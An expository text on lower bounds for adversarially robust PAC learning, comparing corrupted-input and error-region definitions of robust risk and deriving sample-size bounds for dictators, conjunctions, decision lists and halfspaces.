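# Lower bounds for robust learning under distribution shift

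## Learning from samples and two definitions of robust error

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner builds a classifier from correctly labeled training examples. In the usual theory, the test inputs are new but come from the same source as the training examples. In robust learning, an adversary may alter each test input slightly, or the test inputs may come from a different source. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it, for example by classifying a school bus as an ostrich.

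A lower bound for robust learning is a theorem about how many training examples any learner needs to pass the harder test. That number depends on which of two common definitions of error on an altered input is used. Proofs from 2026 show that, under one definition, the worst-case number of examples is no larger than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Under the other, no number of examples is enough in general, even if the adversary can change only a single bit.

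### The PAC model and its sample size

Most of the theory builds on the model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown distribution D produces inputs x, and an unknown function c, the target, gives each input a label, 0 or 1. The learner receives m independent labelled examples and outputs a classifier h, its hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh input:

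err(h) = Pr over x from D of [h(x) ≠ c(x)].

The accuracy parameter ε is the error we tolerate, since a finite sample will miss some rare inputs. The confidence parameter δ is the probability we allow that the learner's error exceeds ε, since a sample can be unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size m for which some learner achieves err(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

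If the target could be any function, the training labels would give no information about the labels of inputs outside the sample. Theorists therefore fix a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers such as all straight-line boundaries in the plane, and measure how rich it is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can label them in every possible way.

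Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, illustrates this with lines in the plane. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled with 0s and 1s in eight ways, and for each labelling some line puts the 1s on one side and the 0s on the other. No set of four points has this property. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So d = 3 here, and d = n + 1 for flat boundaries in n dimensions.

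When the target belongs to the class, the number of examples that a learner needs is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This many examples are sufficient and, up to a constant factor, necessary. With d = 3 and ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 760. Any learner that picks a hypothesis from the class that fits the whole sample achieves this rate up to an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. In 2016 Steve Hanneke found an algorithm that removes this factor.

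The argument for necessity dates from the 1980s, and its main idea returns in the robust setting. It uses d points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε evenly. A fair coin flip determines the label of each of these rare points. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a target for every outcome of the flips. A learner that draws fewer than (d − 1)/(16ε) examples will miss each rare point with probability at least one half. It can only guess the label of a point it missed, and it guesses wrong with probability one half. Its expected error is therefore at least 8ε × ½ × ½ = 2ε, twice the allowed error. The log(1/δ) term comes from the chance that the sample contains no rare points.

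### What a lower bound rules out

For every learner that uses too few examples, there is a target and a distribution on which it fails, and these may differ from learner to learner. The theorem covers learners with unlimited computing time, so faster hardware or a cleverer search does not help. The result does not imply that learning is hard on real data, since the distribution in the argument above puts nearly all its weight on one point, which few real data sets do.

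The strength of a bound depends partly on whether it is distribution-free or distribution-specific. In the distribution-free setting, the learner must succeed on every distribution, so one hard distribution is enough to prove a lower bound. In the distribution-specific setting, the distribution is fixed in advance, for instance as uniformly random bits, and the learner may use whatever it knows about it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point out in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* that hardness on one fixed distribution is the stronger negative result. A guarantee of success, however, is stronger when it is distribution-free.

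The number of extra examples that robustness requires can also differ between the two settings. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robustness does not increase the distribution-free sample size under the first definition of error below. Schmidt and colleagues had shown in 2018 that for certain pairs of Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples, while robust learning takes at least about √n, up to a logarithmic factor. These results are consistent because the distribution-free sample size for linear classifiers in n dimensions is already proportional to n, which is more than √n. The Gaussian problem takes unusually few examples without an adversary, and adding one removes part of that advantage.

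### Perturbations and the learners that face them

A perturbation map U describes what the adversary can do. It assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may put in its place. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ρ. For strings of n bits, it can be the set of strings that differ from x in at most ρ places. The number ρ is the perturbation budget. Usually U(x) contains x itself, and if it contains nothing else, the problem is ordinary PAC learning. The adversary acts only at test time, so the training examples are clean.

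The more common definition of robust error takes the label y of the original input as the right answer for every perturbation of it:

corrupted-input risk of h = Pr over (x, y) of [some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y].

Gourdeau calls this the constant-in-the-ball risk, because h avoids an error at x only if it labels x correctly and gives every point in U(x) that same label.

This definition suggests an obvious learning method. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) goes through the hypothesis class and chooses an h with the fewest training examples that it misclassifies under some perturbation. In symbols, it minimizes

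(1/m) × the number of training examples (x, y) for which some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

Engineers approximate this with adversarial training, which fits a neural network to the training examples and to perturbed versions of them. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM.

RERM is a proper learner, meaning that its output always belongs to the hypothesis class. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of the class. In ordinary PAC learning, the restriction to proper learners increases the amount of data needed by at most the logarithmic factor that Hanneke removed. With an adversary, the restriction can make learning impossible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs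 a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, including RERM, can learn robustly.

Results also differ in what they assume about the best hypothesis in the class. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class has zero risk, and the learner must achieve risk at most ε. In the agnostic setting, such a hypothesis may not exist, so the learner must come within ε of the best risk in the class. This requires a larger sample, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Realizability is a strong assumption under corrupted-input risk. A hypothesis can have zero risk only if the perturbation sets of inputs labelled 1 never overlap those of inputs labelled 0 (leaving aside inputs of probability zero), because it would have to give both labels to any point z in the overlap.

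### When the right answer moves with the input

Suppose that the perturbation really does change what the input is. A handwritten 3 becomes an 8 with a few strokes of the pen, and a classifier that then answers "8" has arguably done its job. Corrupted-input risk counts that answer as an error. The other definition asks for the target's label at the perturbed input:

error-region risk of h = Pr over x of [some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)].

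This risk is named after the error region, the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. The adversary wins if it can push x into that set. Gourdeau calls this the exact-in-the-ball risk because h must equal c exactly throughout U(x).

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of robust error in the literature by whether they compare h(z) with the old label c(x), the new label c(z), or the classifier's earlier answer h(x). Comparison with h(x) measures only whether the prediction is stable, so it counts no error when the classifier gives the same wrong answer on x and z. Most sample-size theory compares h(z) with c(x) or c(z).

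If perturbations never change the true label, so that c(z) = c(x) for every z in U(x), then the two conditions are equivalent and the two risks are equal. This assumption is reasonable for small changes to photographs of boats and dogs, but less so for handwritten digits, where Gourdeau shows an example that could be read as a 1 or a 7.

Without that assumption, neither risk bounds the other. For example, let the input be the number 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let the adversary move it by at most 2. The target labels numbers 1 if they are at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hypothesis uses a threshold of 5 instead. It outputs 0 everywhere within 2 of 0 and 1 everywhere within 2 of 10, so its corrupted-input risk is zero. But the adversary can move 0 to 1.5, where the target outputs 1 and the hypothesis outputs 0, so its error-region risk is ½. The target itself has an error-region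 risk of zero, as always, but a corrupted-input risk of ½.

Parity functions maximize the disagreement. Let the input be n uniformly random bits. The target outputs 1 if the number of ones in some fixed non-empty set of positions is odd. The adversary may flip one bit.

- The target has corrupted-input risk 1. Whatever x is, one flip in a relevant position changes the target's output, which then differs from the label of x.
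- The constant function 0 has corrupted-input risk ½. The adversary cannot change its output, and it is wrong on exactly the half of inputs whose label is 1.
- Under error-region risk the target scores 0 and the constant scores 1, because every input either has label 1 or is one flip away from an input that does.

No classifier has lower corrupted-input risk than the constant classifier, so a learner can minimize this risk here without using the data. Each input x can be paired with the input x′ that differs from it only in one chosen relevant position. The two have opposite labels, and each is an allowed perturbation of the other. A classifier that is robustly correct at x must give x the label c(x), but one that is robustly correct at x′ must give x the opposite label. No classifier can do both, so every classifier fails on at least half of all inputs.

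The target can also have a higher corrupted-input risk than a constant function when it is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 if a certain k bits are all 1. Conjunctions are much less sensitive to bit flips than parity, where flipping any relevant bit changes the label. Gourdeau computes that with one allowed flip and uniform inputs, the target has corrupted-input risk (k + 1)/2^k, while the constant 0 has 1/2^k. For k = 3, these risks are ½ and ⅛.

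Corrupted-input risk can also make a hypothesis look more robust than it is. Suppose the target is a conjunction of 3 bits and the learner outputs a conjunction of 20 bits that includes those 3. This can easily happen with Find-S, a textbook algorithm that starts from the conjunction of all the variables and deletes only those that the positive examples rule out. The ordinary error is about 12.5%. With four allowed flips, the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues put the corrupted-input risk at about 13%, but the error-region risk is 100%. From any input, the adversary can set the 3 shared bits to 1 with at most three flips and use the fourth, if necessary, to set one of the hypothesis's other 17 bits to 0, so that the target outputs 1 and the hypothesis outputs 0.

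### Which risk the sample can measure

These arguments favour error-region risk, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default, but it is hard to measure. To check for a corrupted-input error at a training example (x, y), we need only the label y and the values of h on U(x). Searching all of U(x) may take a long time, but it requires no further labels. To check for an error-region error, we need the target's labels at points near x, which the sample does not contain. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-input definition for this reason, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still describes it as more convenient. Diochnos and colleagues answer that how to define a risk and how to estimate it are separate questions. That seems right, and corrupted-input risk is a good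 substitute where perturbations preserve the true label.

The choice of definition affects sample complexity because it changes how much information each example gives the learner. Under corrupted-input risk, a single example (x, y) gives the required answer on all of U(x), which may contain infinitely many points. The learner can in effect enlarge its sample by adding every perturbation with the label y. Gourdeau notes that the 2019 guarantee of Montasser and colleagues relies on this step. Under error-region risk, an example gives the label at only one point. Two targets can then agree on every training input and differ one bit away from each of them, which makes distribution-free learning impossible for all but trivial classes.

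The two definitions differ more as the adversary's budget grows. When the adversary can turn any input into any other, a constant classifier minimizes corrupted-input risk, but zero error-region risk requires the learner to match the target on every possible input.

### A perturbed test set as a shifted distribution

An adversary who edits test inputs one at a time also changes their distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) made this precise. For a fixed hypothesis h, the adversary moves each example (x, y) to (z, y), where z is the allowed perturbation of x on which h does worst. This turns the distribution P into a new one, P′, and the ordinary error of h on P′ equals its corrupted-input risk on P. Because P′ depends on h, there is no single shifted distribution for which a learner could prepare. But P′ is never far from P, because no allowed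 perturbation moves an example by more than ρ.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that an adversary who perturbs each input by at most ρ can inflict exactly the same risk on h as one who replaces the input distribution of each class with any distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ρ. This distance is, roughly, the smallest r such that one can rearrange the first distribution into the second without moving any of the probability by more than r. If the second adversary's budget instead limits only the average distance moved, that adversary becomes at least as strong as the first, since it can leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way.

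In these equivalences, the moved inputs keep their old labels, so the relation between inputs and labels also changes wherever a perturbation crosses the target's boundary. Under error-region risk, each moved input gets the target's label, so the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

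## Two targets that agree on every training example

Under error-region risk, a learner must match the target on inputs it may never see. The two-point argument uses two possible targets that give the same label to every training example but different labels to inputs one step away. The training examples don't determine which target is the real one, so any classifier the learner outputs will be wrong for at least one of the two.

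### Two bits that are always equal

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. The inputs are strings of n bits, and the class consists of n functions, called dictators, each of which outputs one bit of the input. The target is either c₁, which outputs the first bit, or c₂, which outputs the second. In the training distribution, the first two bits are always equal, and the other bits are independent fair coin flips. A real data set could contain such a pair if it recorded the same fact twice, for instance whether a patient is under 18 and whether the patient is a minor.

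Ordinary learning is easy here. Each of the other n − 2 dictators disagrees with the target on half of all inputs, so it fits m examples with probability 2^(−m). With n = 1,000, 17 examples are enough to rule out all 998 with probability at least 99%. That leaves c₁ and c₂, and the learner can output either, since both have zero ordinary error.

Now let the adversary flip one bit. Every input x has equal first bits, so flipping the first one gives a string z in which they differ. The two targets disagree at z, and the learner's hypothesis h can match only one of them there. Each x therefore counts as an error against at least one target, which means that

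(risk of h against c₁) + (risk of h against c₂) ≥ 1.

Suppose a fair coin decides which target is real. The learner sees the same sample either way, so it outputs the same h, and the average of the two risks is at least ½. The learner's expected risk is therefore at least ½ for at least one of the targets. This argument does not depend on the sample size m, so more examples do not lower the bound. Randomizing does not help either, because the learner's random choices cannot depend on which target is real.

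This rules out a PAC guarantee. A learner whose risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ has an expected risk of at most ε + δ. So no learner can achieve even ε = δ = 0.2 on both targets.

The learner does best to commit to c₁ or c₂, though it may pick the wrong one. Compromising between them increases its risk. Suppose h outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. If the target is c₁, the adversary changes the bits to 10, where c₁ outputs 1 and h outputs 0. If the target is c₂, the adversary changes them to 01. The adversary can make either change by flipping one bit of any input, so h has risk 1 against both targets.

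### The triangle inequality

The same reasoning works for any two targets and any perturbation map. Write R(h, c) for the error-region risk of h when the target is c. Then R(c₁, c₂) is the probability that the adversary can move an input to a point where the two targets disagree. For every h,

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

If x counts towards the left-hand side, then c₁(z) ≠ c₂(z) for some z in U(x). Since h(z) is either 0 or 1, it differs from c₁(z) or c₂(z), so x also counts towards at least one of the risks on the right. The inequality follows because the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

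Dividing by two shows that when a fair coin flip picks the target, the average risk of h is at least ½ R(c₁, c₂). In the two-bit example, R(c₁, c₂) = 1, so the bound is ½.

Sometimes a sample can tell the targets apart but usually does not. If p is the probability that c₁ and c₂ agree on the whole sample, then the learner's expected risk, averaged over the coin flip, is at least

½ × p × R(c₁, c₂).

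A pair of targets is hard if the two targets agree on a typical sample and the adversary can usually reach a point where they disagree.

### Only trivial classes escape

Replacing dictators with a more restricted class almost never avoids the problem. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, against an adversary who can flip one bit, a class is efficiently robustly learnable over all distributions if and only if it is trivial. They call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and those functions differ on every input. "Efficiently" here means that the number of examples grows at most polynomially with n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the target's description.

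A class consisting of a function and its negation, such as the two constant functions, is trivial. The learner can identify the target, and therefore every label, from a single labelled example.

Every other class contains a hard pair. A function has only one negation, so a non-trivial class must include two functions, c₁ and c₂, that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we turn the first input into the second by flipping one bit at a time, some flip must take us from an input z on which the functions agree to an input z′ on which they disagree.

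The quickest way to complete the proof is to choose a distribution that always produces z. The sample then consists of m copies of z with the same label, the adversary moves z to z′, and the average risk is at least ½ for every m. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses a distribution of this kind for conjunctions, with the all-zero string as the only input. One target outputs 1 if the first ρ bits are all 1, and the other outputs 1 if the first ρ + 1 bits are all 1. An adversary that can flip up to ρ bits sets the first ρ bits to 1, and the two targets then give different outputs.

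The 2019 proof uses a distribution with full support, meaning that every string has positive probability. This avoids the objection that these adversaries produce inputs that could never occur naturally. Let I be the set of positions that affect c₁ or c₂. Each bit in I equals the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny, and each remaining bit is a fair coin flip. The bits are independent, so this is a product distribution.

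An input matches z at every position in I with probability at least 1 − nη. The targets agree on such an input, because they agree on z and depend on no other bits. So they agree on all m examples with probability at least 1 − mnη. But the flip that turns z into z′ also makes the targets disagree when the adversary applies it to any matching input, so R(c₁, c₂) is at least 1 − nη. Together these give

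average expected risk ≥ ½ × (1 − (m + 1)nη).

If η shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in n, this bound stays close to ½ for any polynomial number of examples. With n = 100 and η = 2^(−50), the average risk is still above 0.4999 after a billion examples.

An ordinary learner can ignore the strings that do not match z, since mistakes on them add at most nη to its risk. With an adversary, a mistake at a single string can add the total probability of all the strings from which the adversary can reach it. Gourdeau and colleagues use this fact to show that, for any fixed distribution on n-bit strings, a sufficiently low error-region risk forces h to equal the target everywhere within the adversary's reach. For 100 uniformly random bits and one flip, however, the risk must be below 101/2^100, so a classifier can have a very small error-region risk and still be wrong on many strings.

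### When more data helps

The two distributions above prevent learning in different ways. When the first two bits are always equal, the targets agree on every training example, so, as Gourdeau points out, even an infinite sample would not reveal which target is correct. The argument also works without an adversary if test inputs come from a distribution in which the two bits can differ.

Under the product distribution, a training example can distinguish the two targets but rarely does. If the targets are the two dictators, they disagree on a random input with probability 2η(1 − η). With η = 2^(−50), the learner needs about 560 trillion examples, on average, to see one on which they disagree, and that example is enough to tell them apart. More generally, if every n-bit string has positive probability, a large enough sample will contain all of them, and the learner can copy the target's labels.

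The sample size needed depends on the distribution. A distribution-free guarantee requires a sample size m fixed before the distribution is chosen, and for any m we can then set η = 1/(100n(m + 1)), which keeps the average risk at 0.495 or more. Rarely distinguished targets are therefore nearly as bad as unidentifiable ones in the distribution-free setting, even if every string can occur. The difference matters to someone with one particular data source, because more of the same data will eventually separate targets that are merely hard to distinguish, while unidentifiable targets require another kind of data or an extra assumption.

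### The same two bits under corrupted-input risk

Corrupted-input risk uses only the labels of unperturbed inputs, and in the two-bit example c₁ and c₂ agree on all of those. A hypothesis therefore has the same corrupted-input risk whether the target is c₁ or c₂, so the learner doesn't need to determine which one it is.

The adversary can still force errors, much as it did with parity functions. Suppose the first two bits are 00 or 11 with equal probability. Two inputs that differ only in those bits have opposite labels, but flipping one bit turns either into the same string beginning 01, so every classifier has risk at least ½. The constant functions achieve ½, while both targets have risk 1.

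The problem is therefore not realizable, and only the agnostic guarantees of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri apply. Every dictator has risk 1 on this distribution, so those guarantees are vacuous for the class of dictators. If we add the two constant functions to the class, the learner can achieve risk close to ½, which is the lowest possible.

Both definitions therefore give ½, for different reasons. The target is a perfect classifier under error-region risk, but the learner has no way to find it, whereas no good classifier exists under corrupted-input risk.

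### What a stable label adds

When the problem is realizable under corrupted-input risk, some hypothesis in the class fits the training examples and all their perturbations. Two hypotheses that are both robustly correct on a training example must agree on every perturbation of it that the adversary can make. A hard pair has to disagree on such a perturbation, so its two hypotheses cannot both be robustly correct on that example.

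Hanneke and Shaeiri rely on this at a key step of their proof. They run RERM on many random subsets of the sample and combine the resulting hypotheses by vote. If a subset includes the example (x, y), its hypothesis must output y on every perturbation of x, so any hypothesis that is wrong on a perturbation of x comes from a subset that left out that example. This lets them bound the number of mistakes. The step fails under error-region risk. In the two-bit example, c₁ fits every training example, but if c₂ is the target, c₁ is wrong on an input one bit flip away from each of them.

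A variant with more copies shows how much the two definitions of risk can differ on the same data. Let the first six bits always be equal, and let the adversary flip two bits. One possible target is the majority of bits 1 to 3, and the other is the majority of bits 4 to 6. The adversary can make them disagree by flipping bits 1 and 2, so every learner has an average error-region risk of at least ½. The classifier that outputs 1 if at least four of the six bits are 1 has zero corrupted-input risk, because two flips cannot change its output on any input that occurs, but its error-region risk is 1 against both targets. All three functions are linear classifiers, and by Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to reach corrupted-input risk ε.

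If the adversary can flip only one bit, neither majority changes. The two targets then agree on every input the adversary can produce, so the learner can safely output either.

### Assumptions that could rule out hard pairs

The theorem on trivial classes implies that choosing a smaller hypothesis class is not enough. We must assume something about the distribution, or about how the target relates to it, unless the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses.

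The two-bit example may be unfair. Gourdeau suggests that when one feature duplicates another, a string in which the copies differ may not be a meaningful input, and it is unclear how to measure robustness there. This argument is reasonable for accidental errors but less convincing for a deliberate attacker, who might well falsify one of two redundant fields.

Another approach is to define the right answer on inputs that never occur. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give each such point the label of the nearer class and break ties arbitrarily. This often turns a hard pair into a single target. But in the two-bit example, every string with unequal first bits is one flip from an input labelled 0 and one flip from an input labelled 1, so all of them are ties. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) proposes a different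 classifier, the "neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal", for robust learners to approach as the sample grows. Nearest-neighbour methods converge to it if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, and in general this growth is necessary.

A more direct assumption is a margin, which requires that no allowed perturbation changes the true label. This excludes both dictators in the two-bit example. Even with a margin, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves for some settings. The paper also gives an upper bound for inputs with n coordinates between 0 and 1. If some classifier stays correct when every coordinate moves by up to ρ, then 37 × ⌈1/ρ⌉^n examples are enough for 99% average accuracy against perturbations half that size. The factor ⌈1/ρ⌉^n is the number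 of cells of side at most ρ needed to fill the space. Two data points in the same cell must share a label, since each is an allowed perturbation of the other. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 37,000 examples in three dimensions and 370 billion in ten.

We can also limit how rare the informative inputs are. A distribution on bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α. Uniformly random bits have α = 1. If two bits are always equal, no α works, because flipping one of them gives a string with probability zero. The product distribution in the proof satisfies the condition only if α is at least about 1/η, which is 2^50 in the numerical example.

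The journal version of *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proved that parity functions, which include the dictators, become robustly learnable when α is fixed. If two parities depend on different sets of positions, some position affects only one of them. Given all the other bits, the bit at that position decides whether the parities agree. Each of its values has probability at least 1/(1 + α), so the parities disagree with at least that probability. With α = 3, a learner that finds a parity with an ordinary error below 25% has therefore found the target, and its error-region risk is zero for any budget. Other classes can lack this guarantee. For example, two different long conjunctions may rarely disagree even when the bits are uniformly random.

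## How the number of samples grows with the size of the perturbation

A conjunction of 20 bits outputs 1 on about one in a million uniformly random inputs. Without an adversary, a learner can always output 0 and almost always be right. But an adversary who can flip ten bits can change more than half of all inputs into ones where the conjunction outputs 1, so the learner has to know which 20 bits matter. Only examples labelled 1 would reveal those bits, and such examples almost never appear in the training data. An adversary who can flip more bits can satisfy longer conjunctions, for which examples labelled 1 are even rarer.

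### Two conjunctions that share no bits

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses this observation to prove a lower bound on the sample size under error-region risk. Each input consists of n uniformly random bits, where n is at least 4ρ, and the adversary may flip up to ρ of them. The class consists of monotone conjunctions. The target c₁ outputs 1 if the first 2ρ bits are all 1, and the target c₂ outputs 1 if the next 2ρ bits are all 1.

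Each target outputs 1 with probability 2^(−2ρ), or 4^(−ρ). The two depend on separate bits, so the probability that both label all m training examples 0 is

(1 − 4^(−ρ))^(2m).

Whichever target is real, a learner has an even chance of seeing only zeros in m examples when m is about 0.35 × 4^ρ.

The adversary can nevertheless drive the targets apart. Among the 2ρ bits of c₂, at least half are already 1 with probability above ½. The adversary then needs at most ρ flips to set the rest to 1, which makes c₂ output 1. These flips leave the bits of c₁ alone, so c₁ still outputs 0, except on the rare inputs where it output 1 to begin with. Therefore

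R(c₁, c₂) ≥ ½ × (1 − 4^(−ρ)).

The targets c₁ and c₂ agree on the whole sample with probability ½, so by the triangle inequality the learner's average risk is at least ½ × ½ × R(c₁, c₂), or about ⅛.

For ρ = 10, the conjunctions have 20 bits each and 4^ρ is 1,048,576. With about 363,000 examples, the two targets look identical with probability ½, so the average risk is at least about ⅛. This bound rules out a guarantee with ε = δ = 0.06. The adversary can also change the bits of c₁, and counting both options raises R(c₁, c₂) to 0.83 and the bound on the average risk to about 0.21.

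The published theorem says that for every κ below 2, a robust learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples once ρ is large enough. To see this, set m = 2^(κρ). The chance that either conjunction outputs 1 anywhere in the sample is at most

2m × 4^(−ρ) = 2 × 2^(−(2−κ)ρ),

which is at most ½ as soon as ρ ≥ 2/(2 − κ). So κ = 1 works from two flips onward, and κ = 1.9 from twenty. The restriction to κ < 2 only absorbs the constant 0.35.

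The bound hardly depends on the number of input bits. For ten flips, it is 363,000 examples whether the input has 40 bits, a quarter of which can be flipped, or 10,000 bits, a thousandth of which can be flipped. Ordinary distribution-free learning of conjunctions takes a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits, n, so robust learning requires more examples once the number of flips, ρ, exceeds roughly ½ log₂ n, or about ten flips for inputs of a million bits.

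The bound also applies to every larger class, since a learner for the larger class must handle these two targets as well. Halfspaces (linear classifiers) are one such class, because a conjunction of k bits outputs 1 exactly when those bits sum to at least k. Gourdeau shows that the number of samples needed for conjunctions still grows exponentially in ρ even if the learner can ask for labels near its training examples.

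### Why the threshold is about log n flips

If the budget ρ is C log₂ n for some constant C, 4^ρ equals n^(2C), which is polynomial in n. If the budget grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough. Gourdeau and colleagues had already proved this in 2019, along with a positive result for smaller budgets.

The threshold depends on whether the sample contains the combinations of bit values that the adversary can force. A given combination of k random bits occurs with probability 2^(−k), so a sample of polynomial size is likely to contain it only if k is at most of order log n. An adversary with ρ flips can usually force a combination of about 2ρ bits, because about half of them already have the right value. A large enough polynomial sample therefore contains the combinations that the adversary can usually force when ρ is of order log n, but if ρ grows faster, the adversary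 can force combinations that the learner has almost certainly never seen.

This reasoning does not require fair or independent bits, but each bit must stay somewhat unpredictable when all the others are known. The log-Lipschitz condition, which caps the effect of one flip on a string's probability at a factor of α, ensures this. As in the argument for parities, each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least

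η = 1/(1 + α),

whatever the other bits are. Any particular combination of k bits therefore has a probability between η^k and (1 − η)^k. For uniform bits, η = ½. The condition allows some dependence between features, such as a person's height and weight.

Under this condition, with α fixed, polynomially many examples are enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly when ρ is of order log n. The learner can be Find-S, which does not account for the adversary. Gourdeau divides the target conjunctions by length.

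Find-S identifies short targets exactly. Suppose the target has k bits. An example eliminates a given irrelevant variable if the k target bits are all 1 and that variable is 0, which happens with probability at least η^(k+1). It follows that

ln(n/δ) / η^(k+1)

examples eliminate every irrelevant variable with probability at least 1 − δ. The hypothesis then equals the target everywhere, and its robust risk is zero for any budget. With uniform bits, n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and k = 20, the formula gives about 24 million examples. That is roughly 70 times the 363,000 that the lower bound requires for a pair of 20-bit conjunctions.

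The learner doesn't need to identify a long target exactly, because the adversary can rarely make such a target output 1. On average at least ηk of the target's bits are 0, and the adversary would have to flip all of them. Find-S never deletes a variable that belongs to the target, so its hypothesis outputs 0 wherever the target does. The hypothesis and the target therefore agree on every input the adversary can reach, except when it starts from one of the few inputs that are close to satisfying the target. With ten flips and uniform bits, a 35-bit target is long enough to keep the risk below 1%, since the chance that at most ten of its bits are 0 is about 0.8%.

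Targets just below the cutoff need the most examples. For a target of 34 bits, the formula gives about 400 billion, so the guarantee is weak even at ten flips. The number of examples is still polynomial in n when the budget grows in proportion to log n, because the cutoff length then also grows in proportion to log n.

### From conjunctions to decision lists

The positive result extends to decision lists, which are much more expressive. A k-decision list is a sequence of rules, each of which tests at most k bits and assigns a label if they have specified values. The first rule that applies decides the output. A monotone conjunction is a 1-decision list with a rule for each relevant bit that outputs 0 if the bit is 0, followed by a final rule that outputs 1.

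When k = 1, two lists that conflict somewhere within their first r rules must disagree on at least a fraction η^(2r) of inputs. A low enough ordinary error therefore rules out early conflicts. To exploit a later conflict, the adversary has to set r specific bits of an input to values that trigger none of the first r rules, which is as hard as satisfying a long conjunction.

Longer rules complicate the argument because they can share variables, so a single flip may affect many rules. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore look for rules that have no variables in common. If there are many of them, the adversary must deal with each one separately and runs out of flips. If there are few, they consider every way of setting the variables in those rules. Every remaining rule shares a variable with one of them, so fixing those variables shortens it, and the same argument applies with k − 1 in place of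 k.

For every fixed k, a polynomial number of samples is enough against budgets of order log n, but the polynomial can be enormous. Its degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k × (1 + α)^(2k²), and for k = 3 and uniform bits this expression is about 134 million. An earlier proof gives far lower degrees when k = 2 or when the rules are monotone. The high degree is probably due more to the method of proof than to the problem, since the proof uses an ordinary learning algorithm as a black box and requires its ordinary error to be tiny. No known lower bound for decision lists grows with k, so nobody knows how many of these samples are necessary.

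Some classes have no such threshold. One example is the class of majority functions, where the target outputs the majority value of an unknown odd-sized set of bits. On uniform inputs, every bit in the set has a correlation of at least √(2/(πn)) with the label, and every other bit has none. A learner can estimate all n correlations accurately enough to identify the target exactly from order n log(n/δ) examples, so Gourdeau concludes that this sample size is enough for every budget. The class of all halfspaces contains these majorities, but the exponential lower bound still applies to it because it also contains the conjunctions.

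### Error regions that expand to cover almost everything

The conjunction proof relies on a carefully chosen pair of targets. Diochnos and colleagues used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to derive another lower bound, which covers many classes. They show that a hypothesis learned from limited data has a small error region, and that almost every input is close to that region.

Suppose the class contains two targets that disagree with probability 1/(100m). Halfspaces include such a pair, because under a Gaussian distribution, two halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin at an angle of θ radians disagree with probability θ/π. With probability at least 0.99, none of the m examples falls in the region where the targets disagree. At every point of that region, the learner's hypothesis disagrees with one of the targets, so it disagrees with at least one of them on at least half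 of the region. If a coin flip picks the target, then with probability at least 0.495 the learner has an ordinary error of at least 1/(200m).

Such a small error would be acceptable in ordinary learning. But in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all inputs are near any set that is not extremely small, a property called concentration of measure.

The Gaussian case has an exact formula. Let the input have n independent coordinates, each a standard normal variable, and let Φ(t) be the probability that such a variable is at most t. If a set has probability a, then the inputs within distance r of it have total probability at least

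Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r).

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) builds on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Halfspaces attain equality, so no set expands more slowly than a halfspace of the same probability.

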